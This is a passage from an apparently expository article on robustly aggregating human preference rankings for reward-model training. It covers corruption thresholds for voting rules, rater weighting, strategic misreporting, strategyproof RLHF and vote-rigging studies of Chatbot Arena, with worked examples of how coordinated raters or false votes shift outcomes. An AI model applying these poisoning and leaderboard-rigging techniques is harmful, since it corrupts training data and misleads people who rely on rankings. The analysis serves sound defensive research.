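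In simulations with four items, Downward Merge made the consensus much harder to change when the data had near-ties, and the average distance from the raters' rankings hardly rose. It did equally well on rankings drawn from randomly chosen Plackett–Luce models, but made no difference when raters were nearly unanimous or almost completely divided. Setting the limit too loosely puts every item in one bucket, a result that corrupted rankings can't change but that contains no information.

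Some of the improvement comes from how Goibert and colleagues measure damage. One of their two distances counts an attack as harmless if it only turns a tie into a strict order. That makes sense if the developer treats tied responses as interchangeable.

For the 50 raters, a limit of 60% gives a tie between B and R, with G below them. After the six-rater attack, R comes first and B and G tie. B has still dropped, but the attack hasn't reversed the strict order of any pair. If the developer leaves tied pairs out of training, the attack can remove a correct comparison or add a doubtful one, but in this case it can't reverse one.

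### Thresholds for Borda and Copeland

Le Caillec and colleagues derive levels of corruption below which the Borda and Copeland orders cannot change. For $K$ responses and raters who follow a Mallows model, the guaranteed level for Copeland is

$$\frac{1-\phi}{2(1+\phi)\sqrt{2K(K-1)}}$$

and for Borda it is

$$\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{K(K+1)(2K+1)/3}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two responses' average ranks. With seven responses and a dispersion of 0.6, $\Delta$ is about 0.53, and the guarantees are 1.4% for Copeland and 1.6% for Borda.

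These are safe levels, and the order usually survives much more. The Mallows win shares show how much corruption two specific attacks would need, if there are many raters and the corrupted ones replace honest ones at random:

| Seven responses, dispersion 0.6 | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe level | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Attackers reverse the whole true order | 20% | 35% |
| Attackers put the second-best response first and the best one last | 20% | 8% |

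Copeland counts only which response wins each pair, so how far down the attackers rank the best response doesn't matter. Under Borda, each attacker who ranks the best response last lowers its score by six points. With 16 responses, the Borda threshold for this attack falls to about 4%, while the Copeland threshold stays at 20%. Kemeny has the same thresholds as Copeland for both attacks because the majorities form no cycle.

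Le Caillec and colleagues simulated 3,000 agents who shared scores over a network, with corrupted agents holding the exact reverse of the true order. Early in the process, it took less corruption to change the Copeland order than the Borda order, which fits the second row of the table. This does not show that Borda is safer, because the attack on the top two responses changes the Borda order with less than a quarter as many corrupted raters as full reversal, which they describe as the worst case.

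### Recovering the centre of a Mallows model

Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, give a method for long lists of alternatives. They assume that honest raters draw their rankings from a Mallows model, and that an attacker with unlimited computing power reads every ranking and replaces up to a share $\epsilon$ of them with anything. The method's guarantee holds for any $\epsilon$ below 10%.

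Exact recovery isn't always possible. If two central rankings are similar enough, the attacker can make data from one look like data from the other. Liu and Moitra therefore aim to get close to the centre. They write each ranking as a list of positions and measure the ordinary straight-line distance between lists, which is the square root of the total squared difference in rank. Their estimate is within

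$$O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon \log(1/\epsilon)}{1-\phi}\right)$$

of the true centre. The number of alternatives doesn't appear in this bound. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

Averaging positions, as Borda does, offers no such protection. If 5% of raters reverse their rankings, the list of average positions can move by a Euclidean distance of about 1.8 with 16 alternatives and about 29 with 100.

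The method identifies corrupted rankings by their effect on the spread of the data. To shift the average position of some alternatives, the corrupted rankings must deviate from the rest in a common direction, which makes the full set of rankings unusually spread out in that direction. If the normal spread is known, an algorithm can detect the excess and filter out the rankings responsible for it.

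The normal spread depends on the central ranking, which is unknown, so Liu and Moitra begin with a rough estimate whose error is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For each alternative in each ranking, they count how many others have moved from above it in the estimate to below it in the ranking, and how many have moved the other way. If the estimate were exactly right, the counts in each direction would be independent across alternatives and their spread would be easy to calculate. A nearly right estimate gives a nearly right spread, which allows better filtering and so a better estimate. They repeat this until the error is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$.

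The method needs about $(K/\epsilon)^2$ rankings, multiplied by logarithmic factors. For 16 responses and 5% corruption, that is more than 100,000 rankings of the same 16 responses, even before the logarithmic factors. Training pipelines collect far fewer rankings for a single prompt, but they seldom need that many. Liu and Moitra note that taking the majority on each pair is enough when $1-\phi$ is larger than $\epsilon$. They regard this case as less interesting because it excludes very noisy rankings of long lists, but it covers most short lists of responses with a usable consensus.

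A corollary covers collusion. If $c$ of $m$ raters collude, and they make up at most a tenth of the total, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\phi}\left[O\!\left(\frac{c}{m}\log\frac{m}{c}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{m}}\right)\right]$$

The first term limits what the colluders can achieve, and the second is sampling error, which would exist even without them. An earlier result by other researchers allowed only about $\sqrt{m}$ colluders. With 10,000 raters, that is 100 colluders, compared with 1,000 here. The corollary limits the damage from misreporting but doesn't remove the incentive to do it.

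The guarantee also depends on the honest raters sharing one central ranking. If 8% of raters sincerely hold the opposite order, they count as corrupted under the guarantee, just as 8% who colluded would, and the filter may remove them.

In *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015) prove a simpler guarantee that holds for five raters as well as for 5,000 and needs no model of their errors. If the raters' rankings are on average at most $t$ from the truth, the Kemeny ranking is within $2t$ of the truth. No order has a smaller average distance to the raters' rankings than the Kemeny ranking, so its average distance is also at most $t$. Its distance to the truth is at most the sum of these two averages, which is at most $2t$. The guarantee is weak for short lists, because an average error of 1.5 on three responses allows the Kemeny ranking to be the exact reverse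 of the truth.

### Screening raters with known answers

Gold questions are pairs with a known correct answer that developers mix in with the ordinary ones. Developers need enough of them to screen out raters who guess without also rejecting many careful ones. Suppose careful raters get gold questions right 80% of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, about 5% of guessers pass, but about a third of careful raters fail. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, about 6% of guessers pass and only 9% of careful raters fail.

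Gold questions catch a shared bias only if they are designed to. If the correct answer is always the longer one, a rater who looks only at length gets a perfect score, so a useful set would include short correct answers paired with long incorrect ones. Coordinated attackers who can recognise the gold questions can pass by answering them honestly. If a question is a matter of taste, the raters who "fail" it simply disagree with the developer.

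A small set of trusted labels can also correct the training directly. *CleanRM* (2026) treats each label as possibly reversed. Each prompt and response has two error rates, one for marking a good response as bad and one for marking a bad response as good. The method uses a few clean labels to help estimate these rates, then corrects the loss to account for them. Unlike a pass mark, it can account for some responses being harder to judge than others. But it still assumes that each response has one true label, so the people who write the clean labels decide what counts as an error.

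### Weighting raters by reliability

Developers can also estimate each rater's reliability from the votes themselves. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this for DPO in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that every pair has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. For each rater, they estimate the probability of voting A, B or tie given each possible true preference. The algorithm guesses the true preferences from the votes, uses those guesses to update the probabilities, uses the probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates settle.

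Huang and colleagues then give each pair a training weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree. If the raters are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote gets an agreement score of 1 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.03. The final weights vary less than these scores, since even an evenly split pair keeps a weight of one half. They report better results than standard DPO.

Weights like these can discard the votes of honest raters who disagree with the majority. Suppose 70% of raters prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones. Raters' preferences differ for this reason on half of the pairs and agree on the other half. Each rater reports their own preference correctly 95% of the time. With enough votes per pair, the algorithm takes the majority's choice as the truth. A rater who likes brief answers then appears to be right on 95% of the uncontested pairs and 5% of the contested ones, or 50%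 overall, the same as someone guessing at random. Young's method weights raters by their log-odds of being right, so it gives this rater a weight of zero and ignores their votes even on the uncontested pairs, where they are as accurate as everyone else.

The effect is stronger if every pair is contested. The algorithm then estimates that the dissenters are right only 5% of the time and treats their votes for the brief answer as evidence for the detailed one. Also using these estimates to weight the raters' agreement would make a 70–30 split count as about 98–2. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical device and doesn't imply a single correct answer, but that doesn't change the calculation. Having raters judge the same pairs more than once would distinguish these dissenters from guessers.

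Simpler weights have the same problem. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system that updates a rater's weight according to whether they agreed with the weighted consensus. If a rater agrees more often than not, their weight drifts towards the maximum. The weight therefore measures conformity, which matches accuracy only when the consensus is usually right.

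Some methods assign weights to individual comparisons. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the comparison uninformative, and a lower weight reverses the rater's stated preference. The method relies on the assumption that most comparisons are reliable, so a sincere but unusual preference can become a training example for its opposite. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a study of image generators, explicitly aims to protect the majority's preferences by using the model's own predictions to identify "minority samples" and suppress them.

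Such weights are imprecise even when the errors are artificial and random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped 20% of preferences at random and followed 2,000 pairs through training. Flipped pairs got smaller weights on average, but most of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were correctly labeled. The paper warns against using its weights to classify labels as noise. On real data, where some of the unusual labels are sincere, a developer would have even less reason to delete the pairs with the lowest weights.

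### When experts are in the minority

Surprisingly popular voting is designed to find the right answer when most raters are wrong and a few know better. Each rater chooses an answer and predicts how others will vote. The method then picks the answer that gets more votes than raters predicted.

Suppose a fluent response contains a subtle error. Only 30% of raters notice it and choose the plainer, correct response. They know the error is easy to miss, so they predict that 70% of raters will choose the fluent response. The other raters see no error and predict 85%. On average, raters expect the correct response to get 19.5% of the votes, and it wins because it gets more than that, 30%.

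Asking people to predict how often each possible full ranking would occur is impractical, so existing versions ask only for the order or the top item that a rater thinks others are most likely to choose. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) studies when this approach works. In its main model, all raters' rankings centre on the same true order, but experts' rankings vary less around it than everyone else's.

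With two groups, their condition for success depends heavily on the experts' accuracy. For five items and non-experts with a dispersion of 0.8, the guarantee holds with as little as 0.3% of raters being experts if the experts' dispersion is 0.1, but requires about 42% if it is 0.4. The number of raters in their bound grows with the number of possible orders. Leaving out a constant factor, it is about 580 for five items and over two million for nine, though they note that a version using pairs could need far fewer under extra assumptions.

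Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on data from 432 people who ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. It recovered the true order better than Copeland's rule, even from small samples. It also did better in simulations where only 1% of raters were experts.

The simulations don't test surprisingly popular voting where it should be most useful, which is when the majority is wrong. Every simulated group's rankings centre on the truth, so with enough raters the majority is right about every pair and Copeland's rule would succeed too. The method's advantage in the simulations is therefore that it needs fewer raters. It could help more when raters share a preference for long answers, if some of them know that length sways the others.

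The method makes little sense for matters of taste. If 40% of people like brief answers and everyone guesses that only 30% do, the brief answer wins because people underestimated its support.

### Measurements of label noise

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 125,334 of the 321,600 comparisons in the HH preference dataset, or 39%, are noisy. If 39% of labels were independent errors, two raters would agree only about 52% of the time, whereas InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time. Although the contractors judged different data, the gap suggests that the 39% includes many preferences that differ from the estimated truth but aren't mistakes.

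An example from robot control is easier to interpret because the true reward is known. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human preferences contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset of a robot hand moving a pen, and 55% in another. Guessing would contradict the reward in about 50% of cases, so random carelessness alone is unlikely to explain these figures. The raters may have shared a misleading idea of what good movement looks like, or judged something that the reward didn't measure.

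Reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%. With entirely random labels, it was 53.2%. This tolerance is expected, since adding random labels shrinks the average margin by which one response is preferred to another but doesn't change which one is preferred.

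In the same experiments, systematically shifted labels did even less harm, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. These shifts apply to the labels on the rating scale. A shared bias that depends on what the responses contain, such as a preference for long answers, can still do harm because a model can learn it as if it were part of quality.

Most robustness tests would miss this difference. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which picks a fixed share of pairs at random and swaps the preferred and rejected responses. Passing this test shows that a method can handle independent errors. To test for shared bias, developers could instead flip only the pairs in which the shorter response won.

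### Rankings that a few votes can change

A ranking can be fragile even when the votes are honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few deleted votes could change which models lead a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, deleting 0.003% of the votes, or about two in a dataset of around 50,000, was enough to change the top model.

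Because trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores, starting with pairs of models with close scores. It then deletes the most influential votes and refits the scores. Any change in the ranking it reports is therefore real, but it can miss some changes, so a ranking that passes the check may still not be robust.

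The ranking is most sensitive where scores are close, so the result doesn't mean that two votes could push a poor model to the top. The sensible response is to report the leading models as tied, as a bucket ranking would. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller comparison of chat models, were noticeably more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is because MT-bench uses expert raters and carefully designed prompts. Rankings based on votes from AI judges were about as fragile overall as those based on votes from people.

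Checking a dataset of 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer. The check also lists the votes responsible for each change, so developers can read those comparisons and decide whether they reflect carelessness, manipulation or a close call.

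## Limiting the pull of raters who misreport on purpose

Some raters may judge every response carefully but submit a ranking they don't believe, because they expect it to produce a consensus they prefer. Gold questions won't catch them, and neither will repeated judgments, because they can submit the same false ranking again. Ideally, developers would use a strategyproof rule, under which no rater can gain by misreporting.

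### Manipulating each rule

Two of the five raters in the earlier example rank the responses R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. With honest votes, R gets 7 Borda points, B gets 6 and G gets 2. If one of the three who favour B moves R to last place, R and B tie at 6 points. If two of them do, B wins with 6 points to R's 5 and G's 4. These two raters know that G is a worse copy of R, but they rank it above R because R loses a point for each place it drops.

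Raters on both sides can try this at once. Suppose ten raters split evenly between the rankings R, B, G and B, R, G. If they all move their favourite's rival to last place, each response gets 10 points, so Borda's rule ties G, which everyone considers worst, with the other two.

Kemeny's rule is open to a different trick. Suppose four raters rank three responses a, c, b, three rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. With honest votes, c beats both of the others and the Kemeny ranking is c, a, b. The four who favour a can change this by reporting a, b, c:

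| Pair | Honest votes | After the four misreport |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 6–3 | 6–3 |
| b against c | 3–6 | 7–2 |
| c against a | 5–4 | 5–4 |

The false votes create a majority cycle. Kemeny's rule breaks it by overruling the narrowest majority, c over a, and returns the ranking a, b, c. False votes from three of the four raters would have been enough to produce this ranking. Under Copeland's rule, the same false votes turn c's win into a three-way tie.

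Plurality is vulnerable to misreporting with the same nine raters. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with four first-place votes. The three raters who rank a last can make c win instead by ranking c, their second choice, first, which gives c five first-place votes.

Under Kemeny's rule, the four raters gained by misreporting if the developer uses only the top response. If every pair counts equally in training, they gained nothing, because the honest and manipulated consensus rankings each contradict their true ranking on one pair.

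Kemeny's rule does offer some protection for the order as a whole, because no misreport can remove some of a rater's disagreements with the consensus without creating new ones. Suppose another order would remove $k$ of the rater's disagreements and create none. The honest consensus won even though this rater's vote favoured the other order by $k$, so the remaining raters must favour the consensus by at least $k$. The two orders differ on only $k$ pairs, so no false ranking can favour the other order by more than $k$. Borda's rule has no such protection. The two raters who moved R to last place turned the consensus into B, R, G, exactly their true ranking.

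### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

No voting rule removes the problem completely, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, by Halpern, Li and Procaccia, gives the standard statement of their result. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. If a strategyproof rule picks one winner from three or more options, and each option wins under some set of votes, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular rater's favourite always wins.

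The theorem is about choosing a single winner, so it applies to a consensus ranking if raters care only about which response comes first. If they care about the whole order, whether they can gain by misreporting depends on how they compare one order with another, as the Kemeny example shows.

A trained model gives different responses with different probabilities, so Gibbard's later extension to random choice is more relevant. It shows that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one rater's ranking or only choose between two fixed options. For example, picking a rater at random and using their favourite response is strategyproof, but it ignores what the other raters think of that response.

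With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. A rater who judges an isolated pair and cares only about that label therefore has no reason to lie. The rater can have a reason to lie if they also care how the label will affect a reward model's scores on other prompts.

The theorem also assumes that raters can hold any ranking. If they disagree only about length, and each prefers responses closer to an ideal length, choosing the median ideal is strategyproof. Suppose the ideals are 50, 100 and 400 words, so the median is 100. The rater who wants 400 words can't raise the median by claiming to want 1,000, and could only lower it by claiming to want fewer than 100.

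Finally, the theorem shows only that an opportunity to manipulate exists under some set of votes, not that such opportunities are common or that raters can find them.

### Computational hardness as a defence

Halpern, Li and Procaccia mention research showing that, for some rules, finding a successful misreport is computationally hard in the worst case. That difficulty offers little protection when raters rank only a few responses, because a rater who knew the other votes could use a computer to quickly find the Kemeny ranking each possible misreport would produce.

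Under Borda's rule, a strategic rater can often succeed by ranking the strongest rival to their preferred response last, however many responses there are. So although 16 responses allow too many misreports to try them all, the rater doesn't need to find the best one. In practice, not knowing how others will vote is a bigger obstacle than computing time.

The difficulty of finding profitable lies can also mislead developers who test their own rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews rules that neural networks learn from data, mostly for auctions. Designers often train these rules to keep regret low, where regret is the most a participant could gain by misreporting. They estimate regret by searching for profitable lies, so a weak search can make a manipulable rule look safe.

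### Training when raters care about the final model

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who care about the model that training produces. Each response has $d$ known features. Each rater has a weight for every feature, and their reward from a response is the weighted sum of its features. Each of $k$ raters labels $n$ pairs of responses that the developer chose in advance.

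An honest rater labels pairs according to the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights. A strategic rater picks different weights and labels every pair as if those were the true ones. Training is strategyproof if no rater can raise their expected reward from the final model by labelling strategically, whatever the other raters do. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across raters.

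A rater can gain by misreporting. Suppose responses are scored on two features, detail and warmth. Response a scores 0.5 on both, while response b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. One rater values only detail and the other only warmth. If both label honestly, a has a total reward of 1 and b has 0.75, so the model learns to give a. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, a's apparent total falls to 0.5 while b's stays at 0.75. The model then learns to give b, and the first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

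The first rater can use the same lie to defeat MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help whichever rater is worst off. Pretending to get nothing from response a makes the first rater appear to be the worst off.

#### How one rater can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one strategic rater makes the outcome almost worthless. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose ten honest raters each value response a at 1 point and response b at 0, while an eleventh values a at 0 and b at 0.01. Response b also has a feature that nobody cares about, but the eleventh rater pretends to value it at 10 points, the most the method permits. This raises b's apparent total to 10.01, just above a's total of 10. The model therefore gives b, and the true total reward falls from 10 to 0.01.

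The eleventh rater can express this false strength through ordinary pairwise labels. Under Bradley–Terry, a rater with a 1-point preference chooses the response they prefer about 73% of the time, so a rater who always chooses responses with a certain feature appears to care about that feature a lot.

The attack works because the method fits a separate reward function to each rater and adds the functions together, and because the honest raters' preferences are only a tenth as strong as the method permits. One rater who exaggerates can therefore match all ten honest raters. If the developer pooled all the labels on this pair, the same lie would reduce a's win share only from 71% to 66%, and a would still rank first.

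#### Why strategyproof training can lose a factor of k

Any strategyproof method can produce a model whose average reward is only $1/k$ of the best possible. The proof turns an election into a training problem in which each option becomes a response, and each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method then gives a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

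If that rule has a dictator, suppose the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. That response is worth about 1 to all $k$ raters, but the model gives the dictator's favourite, which is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the others. If the rule can only choose between two fixed responses, suppose every rater ranks those two last.

Choosing a rater at random doesn't avoid the loss. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, but all have the same second choice, b. Giving b would earn an average reward of almost 1, while giving a randomly chosen rater's favourite would earn about 0.1. Strategyproof training can therefore fail when a compromise would be most useful.

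The printed proof for random rules has a gap. Picking a rater at random and then choosing at random between their top two responses is also strategyproof, and it would select b half the time in this example. The conclusion still holds, because we can make the example harder by having each rater rank many private favourites of nearly equal value above b.

The limit can't be any stricter, because using a random rater's favourite always earns at least $1/k$ of the best average when no rewards are negative. Each rater has a one in $k$ chance of getting their own favourite.

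### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's labels alone.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that are plausible given the labels.
3. Take the median weight across raters for each feature, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
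4. Score each possible model by the lowest average reward it would earn under any of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic part, stops the algorithm from choosing a model just because the labels contain too little information about it to rule out a high reward.

The median limits exaggeration, as it did with ideal lengths. But with several features, a rater might misreport on one to get a better result on another. The algorithm prevents this by assuming that a model can raise or lower its average level of each feature independently of the others. The best model then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and its minimum if it is negative. With accurate estimates and an odd number of raters, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Each vote has only two options, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite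 theorem doesn't apply.

That assumption is demanding for language models. A response can't be as short as possible and as detailed as possible at the same time.

Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rater can gain at most

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the range of possible models. Most guarantees for this kind of training require good coverage only of the best model. This one needs coverage of all of them, because a lie could push training towards any of them. Raters can't change $\kappa_i$ through their labels, since it depends only on which pairs the developer shows them.

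If raters are honest, the bound on the loss in average reward is roughly

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $\kappa^*$ is the largest value across raters of a similar measure for the best model. The same bound holds if raters follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do.

These bounds are small only when each rater makes many comparisons. With ten features and a coverage factor of 1, about 1,000 comparisons per rater bring the first bound down to 0.1. With 40 raters, bringing the second term of the loss bound down to 0.1 would take 1.6 million comparisons from each. PRISM has only about 41 comparisons per rater, though actual losses may be much smaller than the bound.

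The first term of the loss bound has a more basic problem: the proof relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which isn't true for lopsided preferences. Suppose 60% of raters give warmth a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of +4. The average is +1, so the model with the highest average reward would be warm. But the median is −1 however many raters there are, so the algorithm makes the model cold. The guarantee needs a further condition, such as weights that are distributed symmetrically around their average.

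### Paying raters to be honest

Payments are another way around the theorem. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies a setting where several groups each submit a reward model and the developer trains on a combination of them. It shows that without payments, groups can in most circumstances gain by misreporting, for example by understating how much they like a response that the model already gives often enough.

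The standard remedy is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant for the harm that their report does to everyone else. In the example with detail and warmth, the first rater's lie lowers the second rater's reward by 0.5. The first rater would therefore pay 0.5 for a reward of 0.75, which leaves 0.25. An honest report would leave the first rater with 0.5, because it doesn't change the outcome and so requires no payment. In the example with eleven raters, the liar would pay about 10 points for a gain of 0.01.

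VCG payments could suit companies that share the cost of a model. They are harder to use with crowdworkers, who expect to be paid and have no obvious way to put a price on a model's behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

Other schemes pay raters according to their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which uses other raters' answers when the truth isn't known. In its simplest form, a rater earns a bonus for matching another rater, but this can penalize raters who honestly report a minority view. A rater who knows that 85% of people prefer detailed answers will match more often by claiming to prefer them too. Bayesian truth serum reduces this problem by rewarding answers that are more common than raters predicted, much as surprisingly popular voting does.

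*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who return for many rounds and may lie to gain influence or pay later. Its mechanism makes honest reporting worthwhile, and its total regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

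Many payment schemes address laziness rather than deliberate misreporting. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) designs payments for raters whose effort the company can't observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) doesn't assume bad intent, only that raters will save effort if nobody monitors them. Such payments can make careful work worthwhile, but a rater who wants to change the model may work carefully and still lie. A bonus of a few cents won't deter a rater who expects to gain much more from changing the model.

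### When raters don't know the other votes

Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule is manipulable even if a rater would need to know every other vote to benefit from misreporting. Halpern, Li and Procaccia use a weaker standard, which a rule meets if honesty is a rater's best choice on average, given the rater's beliefs about how others will vote.

If raters believe that the others vote independently from one fixed distribution, almost every reasonable rule still fails to deter misreporting. The results improve if raters treat their own ranking as evidence about other people's, as someone might after studying the responses carefully. Halpern, Li and Procaccia model raters' beliefs with a Mallows population, whose central ranking the rater either believes they know or tries to infer from their own ranking.

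Plurality passes under these beliefs because a rater who expects others to lean towards the same favourite also expects their own vote to be most useful for that favourite. Among rules that award fixed points for each position, only plurality passes when there are three options and enough raters. Borda's rule fails with any number of raters. If a rater's true ranking is a, b, c and they expect most people to agree, b is the main threat to a. Ranking b last hurts b and helps only c, which they expect to lose anyway. Copeland's rule also fails in some cases.

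These results are another reason to ask for a single favourite when only the best response matters. They don't hold if raters learn how the vote is going. In the nine-rater example, the three raters abandoned b because they knew it would lose.

Raters have less reason to lie if they all want the consensus to be correct. *Quantitative Extensions of the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Strategic Agents* (Xia, 2016) models raters who share this goal and each receive a noisy signal about the truth. Under plurality, or a rule that picks the most probable truth, no rater can gain by lying as long as the others are honest. The most probable order is the Kemeny ranking if the noise follows a Mallows model and every order is equally likely beforehand.

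However, shared goals don't guarantee honesty. In Xia's example with four possible answers, everyone whose signal favours the first or second reports the first, and everyone else reports the fourth. Nobody gains by switching to the second or third answer, because neither can win.

Requiring a strategyproof rule would make the ranking less accurate here too. Xia proves that any strategyproof rule that treats all raters and options alike must choose at random between a random rater's answer and a completely random one. With three responses and a dispersion of 0.5, a single rater's ranking is exactly right 38% of the time, and such a rule can't do better than that. The Kemeny ranking, by contrast, becomes almost certain to be right as raters are added.

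### Who would have a reason to lie

Manipulation therefore matters most when raters want different things from the model. Even then, one rater in a large labelling project has little influence. The average PRISM rater, for example, supplied 0.07% of the comparisons that Sana and colleagues used. Raters usually don't see each other's labels, and most probably don't know how the developer will combine them. Raters who only want to be paid gain nothing by steering the model.

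Small pools give each rater more influence. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors each supplied about 2.5% of the labels on average, so a few who agreed to favour one political view could have noticeably affected that topic. Liu and Moitra's bound on coalitions limits the damage in principle, but only if the honest raters share a central ranking.

Public leaderboards give people much stronger motives to misreport, because a high rank is valuable publicity for a company. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) hides models' names until after each vote, but its *FAQ* invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like. The site matters for training as well as evaluation, because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says it shares conversation data with companies to help them improve the unreleased models it tests.

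People with no connection to an AI company may also have a motive to manipulate rankings. Castle's *will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a security vendor's blog post, describes a Polymarket bet on which company will have the best model at the end of 2026. The bet settles according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December, so a manipulated ranking would only have to last until then.

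### Evidence from public leaderboards

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed in simulations that such manipulation could work. It found that people can often recognise a model from its answers even when its name is hidden. In an offline copy of Chatbot Arena, moving a model among the top five places took a few hundred to a few thousand targeted votes. Casting those votes usually required tens or hundreds of thousands of prompts, because the target model appeared in only a small share of the comparisons.

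*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. A vote between two other models can also help the target, because all the scores depend on each other, so an attacker wastes fewer comparisons. In a later simulation, *InterPol* (2026), moving a model from fifth place to first still took more than 20,000 interactions with the site.

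These figures don't show what an attack on the real site would cost, because the site's defenses raise that cost considerably. At the time of the 2025 study of adversarial manipulation, on which the site's developers collaborated, the developers already limited voting rates and looked for malicious users, and they were adding login requirements and more bot checks.

New models are easier targets because they have fewer votes. Arena's policy is to list a model once its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. At that minimum, 100 false votes would be a tenth of the total. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes were of poor quality, whether from apathetic or malicious voters, models could move by up to five places. A suspicious change in rank therefore isn't enough to establish the voters'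 motive.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena told companies when testing of their models began and what aliases the models had. This could have made targeted voting easier, but the study didn't investigate whether anyone used the information this way.

Confirmed cases are harder to find. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports a correction in May 2026 for voters' tendency to favour the response on the left, but its entries from late April to October 2026 don't mention manipulated votes. The site may filter votes without announcing it, so this isn't strong evidence that none occurred. Anonymous online claims of profitable manipulation remain unconfirmed.

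Manipulation of other online rankings is well documented. Castle reports that Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of one song in June 2026 and corrected the song's chart position from first to fourth. A prediction market had already paid out on the original chart, although nobody has shown that the people behind the streams had placed bets.

Evidence about the private datasets companies use for training is even weaker. None of the work on strategic raters described here documents a real case of someone misreporting preferences to change a model. A strategic label can look exactly like an honest label from someone with unusual tastes, so we can infer little from the lack of known cases about how often misreporting happens.

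Developers could look for one sign of deliberate misreporting by asking raters to rank a full set of responses and later asking them to compare some pairs from that set separately. A rater who moved R below G to help B has less reason to choose G when B is absent. If many raters reverse their rankings in this way, and the response they had moved down is usually their favourite's strongest rival, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

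## What the training loss does to the ranking

Even if every rater labels carefully and honestly, the order a model learns depends on how the labels enter the loss. In the earlier example with five raters, two rank the responses R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. Training on all of their labels puts R first, while training on majority labels puts B first.

### Why pooled labels give the Borda order

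Take one prompt with $K$ responses, and suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score $r_i$, whatever scores it gives the others. If $p_{ij}$ is the win share of response $i$ against response $j$, the Bradley–Terry loss is proportional to

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

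$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

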